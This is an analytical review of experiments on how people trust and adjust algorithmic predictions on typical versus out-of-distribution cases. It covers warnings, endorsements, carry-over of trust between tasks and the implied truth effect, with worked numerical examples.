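In the third experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues added fringeliers, cases just outside the training range. They conclude that warnings and endorsements are robust to such cases, though the abstract gives no figures.

Fringeliers are hard to handle with warnings because the algorithm's error doesn't usually jump at the edge of its training data. Suppose the products in the training data cost between $10 and $50, and the company wants to forecast sales of a $51 product. The algorithm's prediction might be 2 units too low, compared with 20 for a clearly unusual product. A range check would trigger the same warning for both. A participant who has learned to add 15 units after a warning would overshoot the best prediction for the $51 product by 13. Without any messages, they might have added their usual 10 and overshot by 8.

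Messages can do this damage to borderline cases and still improve the average. Take ten products, of which five are typical, three are clearly unusual and two are borderline:

| Mean deviation | No messages | Both messages |
|---|---|---|
| Five typical products | 10 | 5 |
| Three unusual products | 10 | 5 |
| Two borderline products | 8 | 13 |
| All ten | 9.6 | 6.6 |

The average falls by 31% even though the borderline products end up much worse. A designer could fairly call these messages robust, meaning that people still do better overall when some cases are borderline. A stronger claim would be that people do at least as well on the borderline cases themselves. The word "robustness" in the abstract could mean either.

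Borderline cases also complicate the test for spill-over. Under a strict range check, an endorsement-only system would show no message for the $51 product, just as for a clearly unusual one. But the algorithm is nearly right about the $51 product, so trusting it more improves the prediction. If spill-over lowers the adjustment from 10 units to 8, the deviation falls from 8 to 6. If contrast raises the adjustment to 12, the deviation rises to 10. An experiment that combined borderline and clearly unusual cases could therefore find that endorsements improve predictions outside the training range because they spill over. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to report the two kinds of case separately.

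A message that gave the distance from the training range would help with borderline cases. "This product costs $1 more than any in the training data" gives people reason to make a smaller correction than "this product costs $60 more" does, whereas a plain warning would be the same for both products.

### How far the results carry over

People who use a forecasting algorithm at work differ from participants in a short experiment. The abstract describes the first experiment as online and doesn't mention the setting of the other two. If those were online too, the participants probably had little experience with the algorithm or the task. A buyer with years of experience may recognise an odd product without help, so a warning would help less. The buyer probably also has a settled opinion of the algorithm, which a few endorsements are unlikely to change.

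But the buyer might see thousands of endorsements. Spill-over is supposed to build up through repetition, so it matters how many endorsed cases people see before an unusual one. If cases come in random order, people see on average one typical case before the next unusual one when half of all cases are unusual, nine when one in ten is, and 99 when one in a hundred is. Researchers need plenty of unusual cases for precise measurements, but including them keeps the runs of endorsements short. An experiment that finds no spill-over could therefore still be a poor guide to a workplace where unusual cases are rare. Long use could also reduce over-trust if people find out how the predictions turned out, because they would eventually see the algorithm fail on unusual cases.

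The order of cases matters in a similar way. The February 2024 version listed by Harvard Business School had "Under Covariate Shift" in its title, while the published version has "in the Presence of Outliers". Both involve unusual cases, but a shift over time would be a harder test of endorsements. People might see only endorsed cases for months, then a growing number without endorsements, and by then they may have stopped reading the messages. If typical and unusual cases alternate from the start, people get early practice at telling them apart.

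The task also suits the remedy. Participants made numerical predictions, which they could correct by any amount, and the bias adjustment framework assumes that the algorithm's errors on unusual cases tend in one direction. A loan officer who can only approve or refuse an application can't make a partial correction. If spill-over from endorsements makes the officer slightly less cautious, most decisions will stay the same, but a few close ones will change from refusal to approval, and those might be very costly.

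The messages helped partly because they correctly distinguished the two kinds of case. An endorsement on a case where the algorithm is badly wrong would push people toward relying on it, and the 28% average doesn't show how often that would happen outside the laboratory.

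## What people do with unusual cases when no message marks them

Endorsements can increase reliance on the algorithm in unusual cases only if people don't already rely on it fully there. Suppose people who see no messages accept the algorithm's price for the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Their adjustment is already zero, so endorsements on other apartments can't shrink it. An experiment would then find no spill-over even if the endorsements made everyone think better of the model. If people instead take $250,000 off without any prompting, endorsements could shrink that adjustment a lot.

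The experiment by Liu and colleagues helps show what people do unprompted, because participants judged both typical and unusual cases and no message marked which were which.

### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues used three tasks. In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In both tasks, participants saw seven facts about the defendant, such as age, race and criminal record. In the biography task, participants read a short online biography and decided whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

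Liu and colleagues made some cases unusual by leaving similar ones out of the training data. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the biography model from texts of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were the unusual cases. The researchers chose cut-offs that made the model's accuracy drop as much as possible, and picked the most favourable of five random samples. In the cases they used, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for young defendants and 7 points lower for short biographies. An ordinary change in the data might cause a smaller drop.

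All three models were linear support vector machines, which add up a weight for each feature or word and choose an answer from the total. That was a simple method even in 2021, and the researchers expected people to find the patterns in deep learning models harder to understand.

Each task had 1,296 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, divided into six groups of 216. They studied a few examples and then judged ten typical and ten unusual cases. While judging them, three groups saw the model's predictions with the most influential features highlighted, and three saw no predictions. One of the groups without predictions had not seen any in the examples either.

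### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

Participants agreed with the model less often on young defendants than on older ones, by roughly 10 points. On short biographies they agreed slightly more often than on long ones, usually by less than 2 points. The table gives the number of groups, out of six, in which agreement on unusual cases differed significantly from agreement on typical ones:

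| Task | All predictions | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | lower in 6 | lower in 5 | lower in 6 |
| Reoffending | lower in 4 | no difference | lower in 3 |
| Biographies | higher in 1 | higher in 5 | different in 1 |

The pretrial result is mixed because participants agreed less often with the model's wrong predictions, which is good, but also with its right ones, which is bad. Still, they became somewhat better at disagreeing with wrong predictions rather than right ones. On typical defendants they agreed with both about equally often, but on unusual defendants they agreed significantly more often with the right predictions in three of the six pretrial groups and four of the six reoffending groups.

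Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting what a defendant will do is hard, and that people can contribute mainly by catching the model's obvious mistakes. They explain the biography result by suggesting that a long biography gives readers enough material to feel confident, so they overrule the model even when it is right, while a short one leaves them uncertain, so they turn to the model. In pilot interviews with 15 people recruited through a university, participants were more confident about biographies than about defendants.

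The confidence explanation can't account for all of the extra agreement on short biographies, because some of it must come from people getting more of them right. The group that never saw the model was more accurate on short biographies (68.4%) than on long ones (63.5%), so the short ones can't have been that hard to judge. The groups that worked without predictions also agreed with the model's right answers more often on short biographies, even though they couldn't turn to the model for help. The confidence explanation fits better for the one group whose overall agreement rose significantly, since that group did see the predictions.

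### Lower agreement without lower reliance

Another reason to doubt the defendant results is that the group that never saw the model also agreed with it less on young defendants, even though its members had no predictions to rely on.

Some arithmetic shows how much agreement can arise without reliance. In a task with two possible answers,

person's accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*),

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *R* is how often the person agrees with its right predictions and *W* is how often they agree with its wrong ones. On typical pretrial cases, the model was right 68.4% of the time and people who had never seen it were right 60.9% of the time. If they agreed equally often with its right and wrong predictions, which is roughly what the researchers found, both rates must have been about 80%. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree only 54% of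 the time. So people and the model were probably using the same clues, such as a long criminal record.

Those shared clues may have worked less well for young defendants. The model's training data included no one under 25, so it couldn't have learned how being 19 affects risk, but the participants presumably had their own views on that. They could then have disagreed with the model more often without noticing that the case was unusual or trusting the model less.

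A better measure of reliance compares people who saw the predictions with people who didn't, on the same kind of case:

reliance = agreement when people see the predictions − agreement when they don't.

By this measure, people over-relied on the model for unusual cases even though nobody had told them its predictions were reliable. In all three tasks, groups that saw the model's predictions agreed with the wrong ones on unusual cases more often than groups working without predictions, though not every pair of groups differed significantly.

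It is less clear whether seeing the predictions affected people less on unusual cases than on typical ones. The reoffending results are weak evidence that it didn't. Agreement was significantly lower on unusual cases in all three groups that worked without predictions, but in only one of the three that saw them. This pattern would occur if people deferred to the model equally often on both kinds of case, but a small difference between groups can decide whether each result is significant.

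People who rely on an algorithm to the same degree on all cases can still agree with it less on unusual ones, because they start with more disagreements there. Suppose people working alone would agree with the model on 80% of typical cases and 70% of unusual ones. If they see its predictions and switch to its answer in half of their disagreements, agreement rises to 90% on typical cases and 85% on unusual ones, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. In general, someone who switches in a share *f* of disagreements keeps 1 − *f* of the original gap. Switching at the same rate on all cases resembles the constant weight that Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in their product study.

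### When following the model was still the better policy

Whether following the model was over-reliance depends on how well people would have done alone. The accuracy figures from Liu and colleagues show how much was at stake. People's accuracy here is that of the group that never saw the model:

| Task | Model, typical | People alone, typical | Model, unusual | People alone, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
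| Pretrial | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Biographies | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Always copying the model on short biographies would have been 8 percentage points more accurate than working alone. Seeing its predictions improved people's accuracy on these biographies in most comparisons, even though they also accepted more of the wrong predictions. On young defendants, the model and the participants were about equally accurate, and neither did much better than chance. Seeing the predictions made no significant difference to participants' accuracy on these cases.

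So most people should follow an algorithm even in some cases that are unusual for it. The one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms is not one of them, because a sensible buyer would have known to cut the price. An experiment on spill-over needs unusual cases like this apartment, where people can do better than the algorithm.

The same accuracy formula shows when more disagreement helps. If agreement with right predictions falls by *r* points and agreement with wrong ones by *w* points, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*) × *w* − *a* × *r*, where *a* is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 55% of the time, people become more accurate if *w* is more than about 1.2 times *r*. For a model that is right 90% of the time, *w* has to be more than nine times *r*. General suspicion of a good algorithm therefore makes people less accurate, and disagreeing more helps only if they are very selective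 about which predictions they reject.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' overrides of the AI's advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Giving participants separate advice for each kind of data, together with explanations, raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the improvement came from people following the AI more often, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad. The experiment didn't separate typical from unusual cases, but it suggests that a change in how often people follow an algorithm is poor evidence that they have noticed where it fails.

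### Professionals

Crowdworkers have little reason to know which defendants are unusual, so professionals might handle those cases better. The recent experiments with professionals don't test this directly.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. The scorers worked alone or with a neural network that suggested where arousals began. Their marks were closer to the clinical standard with the network's help than without it. The network's training labels came from the same standard, so the comparison favours scorers who follow the network.

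The researchers chose recordings on which the network did well, so that the scorers could benefit from its help. They ranked 14 recordings by a score that penalises missed arousals more heavily than false alarms. The four in the main part of the experiment scored between 0.74 and 0.85, while the worst of the 14 scored 0.62. They also excluded two recordings with competitive scores because too many of the network's suggestions were wrong. All the recordings came from the same clinic as the training data.

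The scorers still had plenty of mistakes to catch, since between 27% and 40% of the network's suggestions on the four recordings were false alarms. But the recordings were fairly typical. A test with unusual recordings would be easy to build. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which the accuracy of similar detectors varied considerably between data sets, so recordings from a different clinic might be enough.

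*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares a professional dermatology task with an art task for non-experts. When the AI's advice was misleading, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in the art task but only from 51% to 44% in the dermatology task. Participants whose first answer was right kept it despite misleading advice 85% of the time in dermatology and 67% in art.

The dermatology participants were also less likely to accept correct advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. Their expertise may have helped them recognise bad advice, or they may just have changed their minds less often. Because the tasks and the participants both differed, the comparison can't show that expertise caused any of this. It also covers wrong advice in general rather than advice on unusual cases.

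### When people notice an unusual case unaided

People using an algorithm usually haven't seen its training data, so they judge whether a case is unusual by their own experience. Almost anyone would be surprised by a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which is also unusual compared with the training data. But a 24-year-old defendant looks ordinary and is unusual only because the researchers left young people out of the training data, so someone looking at that case can't tell that anything is wrong.

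Knowing what the training data contain would help people recognize unusual cases. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on machine learning models under covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues describe that experiment as one about people who are aware of the shift. Awareness should help more when it is specific. A participant who knows that the model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over can check each defendant's age, while one who knows only that the data have changed has to guess which predictions to doubt.

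People also have to be able to perceive the odd feature. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested a score for how closely an input resembles the training data. After using the score, participants tried to pick out the inputs that would score high. The researchers measured success with the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs in both the participant's selection and the correct one, divided by the number in either. For example, a participant who picks seven inputs and gets six of the seven correct ones has an index of 6/8, or 0.75. Participants averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for motion data. If half the inputs were typical, someone who picked half at random would score about 0.33.

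People could apparently learn to recognise typical inputs, and they did best with images, which are easiest to interpret by eye. But these participants had practised with the score, and someone who had never seen it might do much worse, particularly with a graph of motion data. A designer can highlight an odd feature to make it easier to spot, though that is already a kind of warning.

Noticing an odd feature isn't enough to correct a prediction. A buyer who sees three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment also has to know that the extra ones add less value than the model gives them. Otherwise they might even raise the estimate. Domain knowledge therefore matters, but it can also lead people to object when nothing is unusual. One pilot participant in the study by Liu and colleagues disagreed with the model because they thought drug offences were too minor to suggest that a defendant would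 violate the terms of release. Another questioned why the model associated violent offences with compliance. The researchers suggest that people facing serious consequences may behave more carefully. Both participants objected to a pattern that seemed wrong to them, which can happen as easily with a typical defendant as with an unusual one.

Even people who are good at a task may not use what they know. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that people trusted incorrect recommendations on tasks they usually got right by themselves. This happened even when they knew a lot about machine learning or were shown that the system wasn't confident. All four kinds of system information the researchers tried increased people's trust in the recommendations.

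People also need enough information about the case to form their own opinion. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who don't learn how a model's predictions turn out judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This check works fairly well if they are usually right when confident. But it tests the model mostly on easy cases, which in many jobs are probably also the typical ones. If people have no confident answer on an unusual case, they can't check the model this way and may rely on the opinion of it they formed on easy cases.

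## Whether trust earned on one kind of case carries over to another

Spill-over requires people to apply their opinion of the algorithm on typical cases to unusual ones. Someone who kept a separate opinion for each kind of case could read a hundred endorsements of the model's prices for one-bathroom apartments without thinking any better of its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Experiments with several kinds of AI suggest that people don't keep these opinions fully separate. But the evidence is clearer that distrust carries over after errors than that trust carries over after successes, and spill-over from endorsements requires trust to carry over.

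### One general ability

In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) describe a person who judges an agent, human or AI, by a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics. In this model, a more able agent is more likely to succeed on any task, and all agents are less likely to succeed on harder ones. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This is a sensible way to judge people, since most modern school tests use models of this form to estimate students' proficiency.

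It can mislead when the agent is an AI, because people know what other people find hard but have a poor idea of what the AI finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they blend the two:

perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for the AI,

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 1, people expect the AI to struggle with exactly the tasks that people struggle with. Dreyfuss and Raux first called this habit performance anthropomorphism and later renamed it human projection.

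An invented example shows how such a person learns. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent succeeds on 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and a weak agent on 90% and 20%. After seeing one result, the person updates by Bayes' rule:

| Result seen | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Success on an easy task | 52% | 46% |
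| Success on a hard task | 78% | 59% |
| Failure on a hard task | 27% | 34% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 25% |

One easy success barely changes the success rate the person expects on hard tasks, but the changes add up. After eighteen easy successes, the number of endorsed apartments in the earlier example, the probability that the agent is strong is 85% and the expected success rate on hard tasks is 62%. A single easy failure at that point would lower the expected rate to 38%, which is below where it started.

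Someone whose reasoning is flawless can come to trust an algorithm on unusual cases because it does well on typical ones. If they are wrong to do so, their mistake is assuming that the same ability determines how well it does on both.

### Beliefs about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They also gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which answered over 82% correctly and did about as well on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. That model is long out of date, but the experiment was about people's beliefs, so it mattered only that the model's errors had little to do with how hard people found the questions.

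Participants solved ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accurate estimates. A separate group made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. The 911 participants who judged ChatGPT expected it to be right an average of 80% of the time. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of difficulty, from around 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. Estimates for a random person fell by about 7 points per 10. People therefore expected questions that are harder for humans to be harder for ChatGPT too, but the effect was only about half as strong as for a random person. They overestimated ChatGPT's accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

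In the next part, about 800 participants saw whether ChatGPT had answered one question correctly, then revised their estimate for a different question, always one of the hardest. A success raised their estimate more if it was on a hard question than on an easy one, and a failure lowered it more if it was on an easy question. Each 10 points of difficulty changed the effect of a success by an estimated 1.6 points and the effect of a failure by 0.8. The hard and easy successes were 80 points apart in difficulty, so their effects differed by about 13 points. For failures, the difference was only about 5 points.

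Dreyfuss and Raux point out that people may also generalise directly from one question to similar ones. Participants made predictions only about hard questions, so a success on a hard question was both better evidence of ability and evidence about a more similar question. Failures distinguish the two explanations better, because similarity alone would make a failure on a hard question lower expectations for hard questions more than a failure on an easy one. But failures on easy questions lowered those expectations more, as the ability model predicts.

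If people think of typical cases as easy, spill-over from those cases to unusual ones runs in the weakest of these directions. Endorsing the model's price for an ordinary apartment would then be like telling people that it succeeded at an easy task, and one such message should hardly affect what they expect on an odd apartment. People also expect less of the AI on tasks they find hard themselves, which gives some protection against over-trust. The apartment with three bathrooms looks difficult to price, so they would probably be wary of the model's figure. But they would not have this protection with a 24-year-old defendant, who looks no harder to judge than a 30-year-old.

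### Using an AI for everything or for nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux analyze the long-run choices of someone who can give an AI easy tasks, hard tasks, both or neither, and who judges how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for humans. This person never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task. If they decide that it has more ability than the human alternative, they expect it to be better at everything. If they decide that it has less, they stop using it and see no further evidence that might change their mind.

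In a second experiment, the AI solved 66% of both easy and hard mathematics problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. For each of 60 practice problems, participants chose the AI or a random person to solve it, then saw whether their choice succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten easy and ten hard problems. Giving the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, while giving all twenty to the AI would produce 13.2.

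Half the participants read about an AI with a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo. The others read about a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point difference runs from roughly 4 to 35 points. In an earlier sample of 309 people, all-or-nothing use was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged how hard the problems were for people.

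The same experiment measured carry-over fairly directly. With Morgan, people who thought well of the AI on easy problems also tended to think well of it on hard ones, but with the black box, the two beliefs were unrelated by the end of practice. How far trust carries over therefore depends partly on how designers present the system. An endorsement that reads "I'm confident about this apartment" might encourage more carry-over than one that refers to the training data, but the two presentations also differed in other ways, so the experiment did not test the effect of wording alone.

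Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference without assuming a single ability. They defined the human generalisation function as how people use what a language model gets right or wrong to judge where else it will succeed. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. The judgements were structured enough for a language-processing method to predict them.

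Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes are serious, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. People may trust a better model even on questions it can't answer. Suppose a weak model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and its failures are so obvious that people use it on only 30, all of which it gets right. A strong model answers 90 correctly, and people use it on all 100. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the weak model gains 30 points and the strong one loses 10. These numbers are invented, but an endorsed algorithm could do harm in the same way if people trusted it on unusual cases where they otherwise wouldn't have.

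### Delegation on an unrelated task

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, directly measured how people delegate tasks to an AI, to test whether they respect choice independence. Choice independence means that someone who would give an AI one task when it is good at two unrelated tasks should still give it that task when it is bad at the other.

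The 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For one crop, they received a helpful rule to ignore the temperature and focus on the wind. For the other, they had to work out the relationship themselves. They saw the AI's errors on each crop in twenty examples and ten practice rounds, then made ten paid predictions without feedback and decided each time whether to use the AI's prediction instead. In some groups the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, and in others it made large systematic errors on one. The researchers also varied the random part of the water need, which was either small and constant or usually absent but occasionally large.

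The table shows how often people delegated a crop for which the AI's predictions were the best possible:

| Crop | Random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | rare, large | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | small, constant | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | rare, large | 71% | 82% |

In the groups where the AI was good at both crops, its predictions for the easy crop were off by about 2.5 units on average, while people's own were off by 8 or 9. Most people should have delegated every time. When the AI was bad at the hard crop, people delegated the easy one 11 points less often, even though they had seen over thirty rounds that it was very good at that one. With rare, large variation, they still delegated less, although their estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop hardly changed. People's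 general attitude to a system can apparently affect how much they rely on it even when they judge its accuracy on the task correctly.

The last row shows the opposite effect. When the AI made moderate errors on the easy crop, people delegated the hard crop more often and had more confidence in its predictions there, although they rated the system as a whole less trustworthy. Erlei and colleagues did not expect this. It resembles the contrast effect, since errors on one crop made the AI look better on the other. The result appeared under only one of the two kinds of random variation, so it needs repeating, but it does show that carry-over isn't always the stronger effect.

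*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 American adults recruited online. They checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures with help from a simulated AI that appeared to be a single assistant. Its accuracy was 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The order of the tasks varied. After every answer, participants learned what was correct and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

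People carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this could come from people who are optimistic about AI generally and always give high estimates. The main analysis allows for such differences, but with only two task changes per person it may not remove them completely. An additional check gives better evidence. When the analysis left out people's own beliefs, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted their starting estimate on the next. General optimism can't easily explain that, because the order was random.

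Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. Participants didn't know the accuracy levels were scripted, and a person who sees an assistant fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. A carry-over of 3 points in 10 might be about right for a real system.

The effect on behaviour was probably small. A person whose estimate was 30 points higher at the end of one task would start the next with an estimate 9 points higher. Based on the study's estimates of how belief affects delegation, that would raise a delegation rate from 25% to about 28%. After each answer, people also revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, so a run of successes should build trust more slowly than in the example with eighteen easy tasks.

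Both experiments used tasks with different names and separate instructions, which probably helped participants form a separate opinion for each task. Typical and unusual apartments appear in the same task, on the same screen, with the same kind of prediction, so more trust may carry over between them, especially when people don't notice that an apartment is unusual.

### Agreement as a sign of reliability

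People often have to judge an algorithm without learning whether its predictions were right. In Lu and Yin's experiments, people in this position took a model's agreement with them on cases they felt sure about as evidence that it was reliable. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues looked at agreement on cases where people were unsure. Homophily here means relying more on a source because it resembles oneself.

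The 493 participants in the final sample predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers had built two models with almost identical accuracy, about 66%, that sometimes disagreed. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, and on those the researchers switched between the models so that the algorithm matched each participant's first answer nine times, five times or once. This let them vary agreement without making the algorithm more or less accurate. Everyone then judged 15 new cases, with predictions from only one of the models.

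Earlier agreement had little effect on how much people relied on these new predictions. Among participants who had received no feedback, the middle-agreement group switched to the algorithm's answer 9 percentage points more often when they disagreed with it than the low-agreement group did, but this result was statistically weak. The high-agreement group didn't rely on the algorithm most. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who nearly always agreed with it may have found it redundant.

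Agreement affected people's confidence in their own predictive ability, which, without feedback, the middle-agreement group rated 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than the low-agreement group did. This could make trust less likely to carry over, because people who have become surer of their own judgement on typical cases may overrule the algorithm more readily on an unusual one. Feedback about outcomes affected reliance more than agreement did. In the low-agreement condition, feedback reduced later agreement with the algorithm from 76% to 66%.

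These results are compatible with Lu and Yin's. An algorithm's agreement with a person's guess is poor evidence that either is right, and participants in the 2022 experiment had also read that the model was well calibrated, so they had less need for other clues. If people already trust an algorithm more when it agrees with them on typical cases, even without any message, endorsements can add less trust. A comparison with a no-message group could then show little spill-over even if both groups trusted the algorithm too much on unusual cases.

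### Errors and successes

The experiment with two crops can't separate distrust after errors from trust after successes. Everyone saw the AI do either very well or badly on the hard crop. The 11-point gap could mean that errors there discouraged people from delegating the easy crop, or that success there encouraged them to. A third group with only the easy crop would have shown how much each contributed. The estimate from the three-task experiment also combines beliefs that had risen with beliefs that had fallen.

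Distrust after errors has more direct support. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The first three answers were helpful and the same for everyone. The last two were useless. Half the participants saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones. For example, when a user asked for the best brand of car seat, one answer explained where to install a seat and another discussed brands of baby food.

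The strange errors reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy on random parenting questions by 80% more than the reasonable errors did. They also reduced the share of participants who asked for a link to the chatbot by 9 percentage points, and the share who used it in the next three weeks by 2 points. Two bad answers therefore lowered people's expectations for questions they hadn't seen. No group saw fewer helpful answers, so the experiment can't measure how much trust the helpful answers had earned.

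Distrust can also spread from one device to another. Human-factors researchers use the term "system-wide trust" when people judge a set of instruments as one unit, so that a faulty instrument lowers trust in the working ones beside it, as in Keller and Rice's 2010 work. Biswas and colleagues describe a more recent study by Richardson and others in which people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one algorithm performed poorly, a "one bad apple" effect.

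If people do merge their trust into a single average, they should also trust faulty instruments too much. Suppose one gauge is always right and another is right 70% of the time. A person who treats both as 85% reliable checks the good one too often and the bad one too rarely. Averaging across typical and unusual cases would produce more uneven errors. Suppose an algorithm is right on 90% of typical cases and 50% of unusual ones, and nine in ten cases are typical. It is then right 86% of the time overall. A person who trusts every prediction at that rate would trust the algorithm slightly too little on typical cases and far too much on unusual ones, even without seeing any endorsement.

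The best evidence that trust itself carries over after a success comes from the mathematics questions. When ChatGPT answered a hard question correctly, people raised their estimate of how it would do on another hard question. Successes on easy questions had a smaller effect. These were changes in belief, and people did not have to decide whether to rely on ChatGPT. None of these experiments isolates a rise in reliance on unusual cases after a run of successes on typical ones.

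### Messages instead of results

These experiments also didn't use a message like DiSorbo and colleagues', which endorses some cases and leaves others blank. Participants learned from results, the AI's answers or how often it agreed with them. An endorsement gives people someone else's assessment of a prediction, and they may never find out whether the prediction was good.

This affects how much trust endorsements should earn. In the example with eighteen easy tasks, each task was a separate test that the agent could have failed. But eighteen endorsements may all come from one range check on an apartment's features. Once a participant understands that the system endorses apartments like those in its training data, the next seventeen endorsements contain little new information about the model's ability. Counting all eighteen as separate successes would raise the participant's expected success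 rate on hard tasks to 62%, while counting them as a single success would raise it only to 46%.

Researchers could find out which of these happens by varying the number of endorsed cases before the first unusual one. If people treat each endorsement as another success, they should adjust the algorithm's prediction on the unusual case less and less as the number rises from two to ten to fifty. If they treat the endorsements as repeated applications of one rule, the size of their adjustments should stop changing after the first few endorsements.

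## What people infer about a case that carries no label

A missing endorsement can be informative. Suppose an algorithm handles 100 cases, 80 typical and 20 unusual. It is right on 90% of the typical cases and 50% of the unusual ones, or 82% overall. A separate check decides which cases to endorse. The check is imperfect, so it endorses 90% of the typical cases and, by mistake, 10% of the unusual ones:

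| | Typical | Unusual | Total | Algorithm right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 72 | 2 | 74 | 89% |
| Unlabelled | 8 | 18 | 26 | 62% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 | 82% |

Someone who knows the rule should trust an endorsed prediction slightly more than they otherwise would and an unlabelled one much less. This is the rational form of the contrast effect. The gains and losses in trust must balance across the 100 cases, so the rarer unlabelled predictions are, the further trust in them should fall.

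Even this person will trust the algorithm too much on unusual cases if they go only by the label. The unlabelled group also includes eight typical cases, which raise the algorithm's average accuracy for the group to 62%, but it is right on only half of the unusual cases in the group.

### Not knowing the rule, or not noticing the blank

If participants think the endorsements appear at random, a blank carries no information and their trust should stay at 82%. Or they might think that the system checks only some cases. If it checked a random half, 63 of the 100 cases would be unlabelled: 50 that it never checked and 13 that failed the check. The algorithm would be right on 78% of those 63, so a blank should lower trust by only 4 points, instead of the 20 points it should if the system checked every case.

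People who overlook a missing label may end up trusting the prediction more than if they had seen no messages. Suppose trust is 82% without messages, rises to 89% among people who overlook the missing label and treat every prediction as endorsed, and correctly falls to 62% among people who notice. Average trust in an unlabelled case then drops below 82% once about 26% of people notice. If 30% noticed, an experiment would show a contrast effect, even though the other 70% had become more trusting on the cases that matter. Researchers would therefore need to look at the whole distribution of adjustments on unusual cases, because the average can hide this split.

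### Headlines without a warning

The best evidence on missing labels comes from research on false news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied the reverse of an endorsement-only system by putting warnings on some false headlines and measuring how people judged the headlines without warnings.

A reader who sees no warning can't tell whether the headline passed a check or nobody checked it. Suppose the reader's initial belief that it is true is *p*, the chance that fact-checkers examined it is *c*, and the chance that they get a headline wrong is *e*. A simple version of the Bayesian argument gives

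belief without a warning = *p*(1 − *ce*) / [*p*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))].

With *p* and *c* at 50% and *e* at 10%, belief in an unlabelled headline rises from 50% to 63%. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. By the same reasoning, endorsements should produce contrast. If the fact-checkers labelled only the headlines they found to be true, belief in an unlabelled one would fall from 50% to 37%.

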